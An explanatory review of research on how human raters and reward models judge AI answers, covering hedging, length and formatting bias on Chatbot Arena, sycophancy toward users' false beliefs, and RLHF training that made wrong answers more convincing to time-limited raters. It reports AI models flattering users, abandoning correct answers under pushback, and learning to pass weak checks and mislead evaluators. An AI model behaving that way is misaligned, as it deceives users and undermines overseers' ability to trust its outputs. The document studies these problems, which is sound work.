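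Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured competence below one half. In their puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI system which piece to place, while the AI system sees the available pieces but not the target. The researchers showed 210 participants recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept the latest placement, undo it, ask the AI system to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Each group judged placements under a different condition. The gold label was the piece the person giving instructions had meant.

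| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | Competence on wrong placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.22 |
| Original message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.43 |
| Description, with hedges on some wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 0.64 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 0.50 |
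| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.70 |

The last column counts any response other than acceptance as the correct verdict on a wrong placement. If all the wrong placements were alike, a majority of eleven people would be right less than 2 per cent of the time if they saw only the original message, and about 31 per cent of the time with a precise description. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong placements would raise that figure to about 83 per cent. The hedges also made the AI system sound less confident, lowering its rating from 86 to 59 on a 100-point scale. This change in wording was enough to raise average competence from below one half to above it.

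A confident tone does not explain all of the 0.22. People who saw only the original message accepted right and wrong placements equally often, because they had almost no evidence and trusted the AI system by default. In the truth-versus-style model, the pull of truth was close to zero. Participants also judged one placement at a time, whereas a rater making a preference comparison can see the better answer next to the worse one.

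The successful hedges depended on knowledge a model would not have, because Poelitz and colleagues put them only on placements they knew were wrong. When they instead added hedges wherever the model's reported uncertainty was high, acceptance of correct placements fell by 19 percentage points compared with the description alone, while acceptance of wrong ones fell by only 7. The form of the warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without improving their error detection.

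More confident answers are not always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, an experiment with 304 participants, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that detailed answers with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Medium-confidence answers were stated plainly, without hedges or phrases such as "undoubtedly". The AI system was always right in the fact-checking task, so the experiment does not show how people respond to confident errors.

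*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a stronger counterexample. When a low-accuracy AI system accused someone of lying, people's judgments were further from the accusation as the system's stated confidence rose. This may be partly arithmetic, since a person who ignores the system and stays near the middle of the scale will be further from a more extreme judgment, but people clearly did not adopt the system's confidence.

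### The penalty for doubt

Preference data also suggest that raters dislike doubt more than they like emphatic certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements expressing certainty and −1.86 for those expressing doubt. The human preference data showed a bias against expressions of doubt, but expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the answers raters rejected (2.95 per cent) than in those they chose (2.72 per cent). *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of research on how models express uncertainty, also interprets the reward scores as a sign of bias against uncertainty in human preference data.

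This fits the quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected, where telling the model to be cautious lowered scores more clearly than telling it to be assertive raised them. It may also mean developers can't solve the problem by removing words like "undoubtedly", because a wrong answer in a neutral tone already avoids the lower scores that cautious answers get.

The preference data alone do not show that raters chose wrong answers. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so raters who reject them may often be right. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a fairer test on reward models, which keeps the content the same and changes only the wording. All the models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer contained a hedge. A reward model that was right 90 per cent of the time would stay well above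 one half after such a fall, but one that started at 60 per cent would drop below it. The same is probably true of human raters.

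## Long and formatted answers: a taste for style or a vote for error?

Raters can see an answer's length and layout at a glance, even when they can't check its content. Much of the evidence on how they respond comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public ranking based on users' votes. Longer answers tend to win these votes, but the votes come without gold labels, so they can't show whether the longer answers that won were wrong.

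### Estimating a model's strength at equal style

In 2024 the site's operators looked into why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, the correction they introduced.

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

chance that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B),

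where σ is the logistic curve from the truth-versus-style model. A regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Style control adds a term for each measured difference in style:

chance that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The four z's compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each γ measures how strongly one of these differences predicts votes. The regression can separate style from strength because no model always writes the longer answer. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, its fixed strength can't explain the difference, so the regression attributes it to length. Each β then estimates how well a model would do against a rival with the same style.

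LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. A difference of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) therefore comes to about 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only about 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. After rescaling, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56 per cent of votes between equally strong models, and an answer two standard deviations longer would win 62 per cent. In the truth-versus-style model, these are pulls of about 0.25 and 0.5. They would lower competence below one half only on questions that raters would get right less than 56 or 62 per cent of the time, respectively, if the answers were equally long. But the coefficient is an average, and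 the pull may be much stronger for some users or topics.

Style control changed the overall ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

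On the harder prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Ranks can make these shifts look larger than they are, since several models had scores close enough to share 6th place. The formatting column also overstates the effect of formatting itself. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

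The same problem affects length. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and gives the example that working through a reasoning problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of the votes earned by the reasoning to length, and a model that reasons step by step would drop in the ranking. A drop under style control therefore doesn't mean that users had been voting for wrong answers.

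### What the platform corrects for now

In April 2025 the platform extended the method to emoji and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that length still had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238, while the number of emoji made almost no difference. Answers with a positive tone beat neutral ones 59 per cent of the time, and very positive answers did so 64 per cent of the time. These win rates are not adjusted for quality, and tone may well correlate with quality. LMArena's own example of a negative answer is also incorrect. It gives a girl with three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, seven sisters instead of one.

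Arena's *FAQ* says the platform uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because such features are easy to add to it. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the style-controlled ranking was the default view for text in October 2026. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the ranking of models that search the web went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there and the operators wanted to study them first.

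Arena's operators have also found biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 they began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Since September 2025, it has also removed the votes of users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. This reduces random error but does not correct a preference that most careful voters share.

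### The version of Llama 4 that voters saw

In April 2025, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 models showed how much a developer could gain by optimizing a model for these votes. In its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta said "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena. But Meta released a different version to the public, and testers soon reported that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than its ranking suggested.

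LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review. In a statement that Willison (2025) also quotes, it said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and announced a change in its policies. The site later added the public version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. In a post quoted in the article, a user put it 32nd.

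The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* adds that turning on style control dropped the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Length, headings, lists and bold text therefore account for little of the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the experimental version also lost rank when LMArena controlled for sentiment, and real differences in quality may explain some too. A regression can correct only for measured features, so a developer who trains on votes can still benefit from any other feature that voters like.

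Voters may have enjoyed the experimental version more, which could be a good reason to choose it for casual conversation. The dispute was about whether the ranking applied to the model that people could download. Finding out whether voters chose false answers would require checking the answers in those 2,000 comparisons against gold labels.

### How much of RLHF's early gains came from length

Votes that favour length have a larger effect once they train a model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined this in *A Long Way to Go*, using Llama-7B, a small and now outdated model. They trained a reward model on each of three sets of preferences and used it to train a language model. Then they grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bands 20 tokens wide. Any rise in reward within a band must come from something other than length, and the rest of the overall rise comes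 from the shift to longer answers.

| Preference data | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to general questions, compared by people | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Answers on technical forums, ranked by upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Dialogue, with automatically generated preferences | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

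In the first row, people chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet length accounted for almost all of the gain in reward. The second row may understate the effect, because those answers were already near the maximum length before training.

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. On the general questions, this model beat the untrained one in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for the model trained with the real reward model. On the dialogues, it won 64 per cent, against 63. They also drew eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest. On the general questions, these answers won only 48 per cent of comparisons, although they were longer than the length-trained model's. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length that the judges liked.

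The judges in these comparisons were language models standing in for people, so the result is weaker evidence about human raters. A second experiment relies less on such judges. The researchers balanced the preference data so that the longer answer was no more likely to win than the shorter one. On the general questions, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned little from those people except that they tended to prefer longer answers.

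On the technical forum data, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70 to 62 per cent, so it could still learn something other than length. The language model trained on the balanced preferences wrote shorter answers than before training, and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard model's answers 57 per cent of the time. Some of the extra length from ordinary training evidently added nothing, even for judges that may favour long answers.

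### Programmers and wrong ChatGPT answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, did have gold labels. They collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and checked them against accepted human answers, documentation and other sources. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and 52 per cent of its answers contained an error. Its answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the human answers, and 77 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material.

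Twelve people with programming experience, mostly students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight sampled questions incorrectly. The two answers to each question appeared in the same font and format. Participants had 20 minutes and could run code and search the web, but could not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They rated 56 pairs in all.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The second figure partly reflects ChatGPT's overall error rate, since it was wrong on 62.5 per cent of the questions. If the 56 pairs had the same mix as the eight questions, about 35 of them contained a wrong ChatGPT answer, and participants preferred it in about 15. Their competence in these comparisons would then be about 0.57.

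Kabir and colleagues also asked participants to rate each answer's correctness, and they recognised wrong answers as wrong 61 per cent of the time. Both measures are above one half, so the study doesn't show the theorem reversing. But the 61 per cent comes from only a few dozen judgments of wrong answers, with a standard error of around 8 percentage points. It is also a pooled average over five questions, and would be the same if competence were 0.45 on two of them and about 0.72 on the other three. In that case, adding programmers would make the majority worse on the first two.

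Seven of the twelve participants said they missed errors because the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. One said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors.

The answers differed in more than length. ChatGPT's were also more formal and more polite, and participants on average rated the human answers as more concise and more useful. The UC Irvine experiment on confidence comes closer to isolating length, since longer explanations there made people trust an answer more without being any more accurate. This extra trust applies to right and wrong answers alike, so in a preference comparison it would favour right answers about as often as wrong ones, unless the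 wrong ones tended to be longer.

### The same answer in two styles

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To isolate each feature, they made pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so any marks left by rewriting would be on both.

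For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness because the questions were technical.

People did not generally like the added features. Across all five, the average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. The human majority chose the longer version 33.7 per cent of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1 per cent of the time. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9 per cent of pairs and the more sycophantic one in about half. But people and reward models both chose the more structured version about nine times in ten.

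These figures seem to contradict the Arena votes, where length helped an answer win. One explanation is that longer answers ordinarily often contain more content, which voters want. The padding is obvious when the extra words add little and a rater can see the shorter version alongside. Jargon shows a similar contrast. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data in which only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4 per cent of the time, far more often than people did in the controlled test. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable in isolation than in ordinary data, where it occurs together with others.

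The preference for structure appeared in both kinds of data. When only one answer in the training sample had a list format, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. That may be reasonable, since a list can make the same information easier to read. It would be a vote for error if raters also chose the list when its contents were wrong. These pairs could not test that, because both answers had roughly the same content.

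The rewriting changed more than length. In one example, the short version has "strengthens muscles" where the long one has "muscular fortification through resistance training". People who rejected the long version may have disliked its wording more than its length. The raters also often disagreed. The reported agreement rate implies that all three were unanimous on only about one pair in six, excluding ties and three-way splits. The overall preference for the shorter version is still more than three standard errors from an even split, but three different raters could easily have reached the opposite majority on any particular pair.

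The paper treats the human majority as its standard, so its average of 39.4 per cent measures disagreement between people and reward models rather than competence. If the shorter version was better whenever the extra words added nothing, the majority was right on about two thirds of the length pairs.

The researchers also tested language models that judge answers directly, and these models' judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness. This is a reason to doubt that people would have rated the length-trained model in *A Long Way to Go* as highly as the simulated judges did.

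### Teaching a reward model that style is not enough

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training examples, 1,000 of them for length. They took pairs in which neither answer had much of a given feature, such as length or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that annotators had rejected. They kept the original label, so the altered answer still lost. These examples weaken the feature's association with winning. When a reward model relies on the feature as a shortcut, it makes mistakes on the new pairs, and training adjusts the model to correct them.

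Changes after this training, in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were as follows:

| Feature | Choosing the answer with more of it | Disagreeing with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
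| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The method worked well for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, but their agreement with people's verdicts did not clearly improve. The method probably corrected how often they chose longer answers without making them much better at identifying which long answers people disliked, though noise in the verdicts would also hide some improvement. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had not favoured the feature more than people did, so pushing them away from it may have slightly reduced agreement. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

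The new examples rest on the assumption that more of the feature never makes an answer better. That is plausible for vagueness, but if a developer trained hard enough against length, the reward model would penalize thorough answers.

### When a preference for length lowers competence

A preference for length lowers competence only where the longer answer is the worse one. But a preference that makes each rater more accurate overall can still make the majority vote of a large panel less accurate. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 70 per cent of comparisons, and the questions are hard, with a pull of truth of 0.3. Raters who ignored length would have competence σ(0.3), or 0.57, on every question. If they all had a pull toward length of 0.5 as well, their competence would rise to σ(0.8), or 0.69, where the longer answer is correct, and fall to σ(−0.2), or 0.45, where it is wrong.

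| Number of raters | Accuracy if raters ignore length | Accuracy if raters favour length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 62% |
| 101 | 93% | 75% |
| Very large | nearly 100% | 70% |

A single rater does better by favouring length, because length is a useful clue on most of these questions. A large panel could have reached nearly perfect accuracy from the weak evidence alone, but with the shared preference it gets wrong every question where the longer answer is wrong. A developer who checked only individual raters' accuracy would conclude that their preference for long answers was helping.

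## Agreeable answers: raters judging replies to a user's false belief

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or sound judgment. A reply that agrees with a user's false belief is always wrong, whereas a long answer may be right or wrong. A rater who prefers the sycophantic reply to a correction has made an error, so these comparisons directly measure raters' competence.

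Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the jury theorem on AI raters. They first showed that five AI assistants, all now long out of date, were sycophantic. The assistants gave a text more positive feedback if the user claimed to like it. They also gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, even if they could name the right poet. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers wanted to know whether the raters were partly responsible.

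### A convincing falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions. About half came from a published set of common falsehoods and a podcast about health myths. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user states a misconception as a belief and asks what the assistant thinks. One user, for example, thinks the sun looks yellow from space. The sycophantic reply is that the user is right and that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white. The truthful reply is that the sun looks yellow only from the ground, because the atmosphere scatters blue light.

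The sycophantic replies had a considerable advantage. The researchers told a model with no training in honesty to write a subtly deceptive paragraph, generated 4,096 versions, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. The model that wrote these replies also wrote the corrections, but the paper doesn't mention selecting them this way. The experiment therefore tests how raters handle falsehoods selected to win approval, and they would probably do better against ordinary mistakes. Sharma and colleagues compare the selected falsehoods to the output of a highly capable but sycophantic model.

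Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. They saw the prompt and both replies, and could not look anything up. Their only instruction was to choose the better reply, so a rater who doubted the sycophantic reply could still have chosen it for its writing.

The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, with about 33 in each, using the probability that Claude 2 gave to each one being true. "Vaccines are dangerous" is in the easiest level, and "Georgia produces the most peaches in the U.S." is in the hardest. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is rough. Claude 2 gave 76 per cent of the misconceptions less than a 1 per cent chance of being true, so the six easiest levels differ by only fractions of a percentage point. The measure is also a weak guide to what crowdworkers believe, since the popular myth that people use ten per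 cent of their brains is in the third-easiest level.

### What a majority of five can reveal

People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the average crowdworker chose the sycophantic reply just over 35 per cent of the time. The pooled average competence was therefore a little under 0.65 on these, and higher on easier misconceptions. Combining several people's votes also improved feedback quality, as the theorem predicts for competent raters.

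These results do not show the theorem reversing at any level, but each level's rate is an average over about 33 misconceptions, and some of those could still be misleading questions. For example, competence on the hardest misconceptions could be 0.65 on every one, or 0.80 on 22 of them and 0.35 on the other 11. The average is 0.65 in both cases, but large panels would be much more accurate in the first.

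| Number of raters | Majority accuracy if competence is always 0.65 | Majority accuracy if a third of the questions are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 76% | 71% |
| 11 | 85% | 71% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 67% |

A majority of five beats a single rater in both columns, so the improvement from combining votes does not rule out misleading questions. For a panel of five, the two columns differ by only five points, less than the standard error of about eight points for 33 majority verdicts. A panel of 101 would make the difference obvious.

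How the votes split on each misconception would be more informative than the average for a level. If competence were 0.65 on every misconception, at least four of the five raters would choose the sycophantic reply on about two of the 33. If a third of the questions were misleading, they would do so on about five. A researcher could then collect fifty new votes on each misconception where this happened, enough to distinguish a competence of 0.35 from one of 0.65.

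### Where more raters would not help

Sharma and colleagues list aggregating the preferences of more people as a possible remedy for sycophancy, but warn that it may be hard to eliminate with non-expert feedback alone. The theorem supports both statements. More votes would correct occasional wrong verdicts on misconceptions that most people recognise, but would not correct the verdicts on misleading questions. In the right-hand column of the table, no number of raters can raise accuracy above about 71 per cent, and the accuracy of a very large panel levels off at 67 per cent.

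Some of these questions may be misleading, because many of the misconceptions are common. The raters were not the users who stated the belief in the prompt, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the feedback more reliable. It probably did, since users judging replies to themselves have a personal reason to prefer agreement. But a rater may still share a common belief, such as that sugar makes children hyperactive, and so find the sycophantic reply familiar and doubt the correction. If most raters share the belief, it works like the prejudices that Condorcet blamed for competence below one half.

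Errors in the gold labels could produce the same pattern. The researchers warn that some of the statements may be true, and the hardest level includes "learning music helps boost your thinking" and "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic". Mislabelled statements are probably most common in the hardest level, because it contains the claims Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. If three of the 33 were true and 80 per cent of raters sided with the user on them, the rate of wrong choices on the other 30 would be about 30 per cent instead of 35. Those three would also look like misleading questions, although most raters were right about them.

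### The reward model's choices

Sharma and colleagues gave the same pairs to the reward model used to train Claude 2. This reward model had been trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and an AI model's judgments of harmlessness. It usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher in 45 per cent of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the crowdworkers' 35 per cent, because the reward model would be wrong on the same 45 per cent of those misconceptions however many times it scored them.

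The researchers also replaced the full correction with a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", and the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the model favours false replies, because a one-line denial explains nothing and would probably score lower than a detailed paragraph even if both were true.

In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the reward model picked the best. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful reply when there was one would still have picked a sycophantic reply about 25 per cent of the time, because none of the replies was truthful. A truthful reply was therefore available for about three quarters of these misconceptions, and in about two thirds of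 those cases the reward model picked a sycophantic one instead. Sycophantic replies probably far outnumbered truthful ones, so only one of them had to be unusually convincing for the reward model to pick it.

Outside the misconception test, the reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated misattributions more often as reinforcement learning went on. Votes on Claude 2's answers also can't explain all of its sycophancy, because it was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

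In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models on three measures of sycophancy and found a similar pattern. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Even where raters are biased, then, their bias may account for only a small part of a finished model's sycophancy.

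### What ordinary votes reward

The misconception test used replies designed to deceive. To find out whether ordinary votes also reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a regression similar to style control, but without terms for the strength of the models. Its term for each feature recorded which reply had more of it, but not how much more. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs held back for testing, compared with about 72 per cent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

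Matching the user's beliefs was usually the strongest predictor of which reply raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger when the researchers left out some of the data or features. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, but somewhat less than matching the user's beliefs. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 points, from 50 to 56 per cent.

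In the truth-versus-style model, a 56 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a pull of 0.24. Suppose one reply matches the user's belief, the other is more truthful, and they are otherwise equal. The regression would then give the truthful reply a 44 to 50 per cent chance of winning. Real replies differ in many features, so a well-explained correction could still win most votes, as it did in the misconception test. GPT-4 may also have judged the replies' truthfulness less accurately than their agreement with the user, which would make the effect of truthfulness look smaller than it is.

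### Votes sorted by whether the user was right

Another weakness of the regression is that users are often right, and a rater who prefers agreement with a correct claim has made no mistake. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore labelled whether users' claims were valid in three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves; a set from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

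An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and whether each reply agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. In two checks, its verdicts matched human labels about 92 and 93 per cent of the time. In more than 80 per cent of pairs, the two replies received the same verdict on inappropriate agreement. Pairs in which only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately were slightly more common than pairs in which only the rejected reply did, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate.

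The gaps look small partly because they include all the pairs in which both replies received the same verdict. For the jury theorem, the relevant pairs are those in which only one reply made the mistake. We can calculate from the published percentages how often raters chose the reply without the mistake in those pairs. The same calculation works for the opposite mistake, strongly challenging a valid claim.

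| Dataset | Chose the better reply when the other wrongly agreed | Chose the better reply when the other wrongly challenged the user |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 42% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 45% | 74% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, pooled average competence was below one half when the wrong reply was the one that agreed with the user's false belief. Each figure is based on at least 2,500 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the labels are right, at least some of these questions were misleading, though not necessarily most. If competence were 0.42 on every question, a majority of 101 raters would be right only about 5 per cent of the time.

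The two columns also give estimates of the pulls of truth and agreement, by the same method as for truth and style. In Chatbot Arena, the pull of truth is 0.42 and the pull of agreement is 0.63. In HH-RLHF, they are 0.02 and 0.34, as if crowdworkers noticed whether a reply agreed with the user but hardly noticed whether the user was right. These estimates are rough because the two groups of pairs differ in other ways. For example, strongly challenging a correct claim is a more noticeable mistake than failing to correct a false one.

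A more charitable reading of the low figures is also possible. The reply that wrongly agreed may have been more thorough or useful in other ways, so a rater could reasonably overlook a minor uncorrected error. The misconception test avoids this problem because each reply deals almost entirely with the misconception. Its raters did much better, even against falsehoods selected to convince them. But they also had no part in the conversation, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages.

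The preference for agreement varied greatly with the type of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while annotators in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. When the user made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points. Higher stakes strengthened the preference for agreement from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but weakened it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

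Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that part of the variation comes from what each dataset asked people to do. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick the reply they like, while an annotator in a study of diverse values may think harder about what a good reply should do. Even in Community Alignment, the result depends on who the annotators are and what they are judging. Among American annotators judging replies to invalid factual claims, the more agreeable reply won 29.3 per cent of comparisons and lost 19.2 per cent, with the rest tied on agreeableness. These figures come from only 375 overlapping comparisons, so they are much less certain than those for whole datasets.

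Replacing the raters with AI judges could make the problem worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues used controlled pairs of replies, and three language models chose the more sycophantic one about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so the results measure preference for agreement rather than how often either group would endorse a falsehood.

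## Answers trained to persuade: a measured fall below one half, and a dispute over its cause

The convincing falsehoods in the misconception test came from a model instructed to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing without that instruction. They measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after training. In one of three settings, the raters' accuracy fell from above one half to below it. Critics later found serious flaws in the training, so researchers disagree about what caused the fall.

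### Reading questions and programs under a time limit

In the reading task, each question was about a passage averaging 5,000 tokens and had two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model picked an option and argued for it. The gold label came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

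Raters saw the passage next to the model's argument but had only three minutes to judge the answer. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about fifteen minutes, so they had to search for the relevant parts. When judging a program, they had ten minutes and could run it on their own test cases.

These raters were more carefully chosen than most crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial they kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task they kept 10 of 20 students, all with Python experience. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. A fully confident verdict on a program paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. Raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after training,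 and nobody judged the same question twice.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the general one from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had typically tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. Passing those tests correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63). True correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now long out of date.

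### Error rates before and after training

Training raised raters' approval rate by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 for programs, but correctness barely improved.

| Task and reward | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after | Competence after training | Competence after training, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
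| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.415 | 0.349 |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.518 | 0.298 |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.543 | 0.521 |

Only the task-specific reward pushed the error rate across all answers above one half. On wrong answers alone, competence fell below one half in both reading settings. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison between them is fair.

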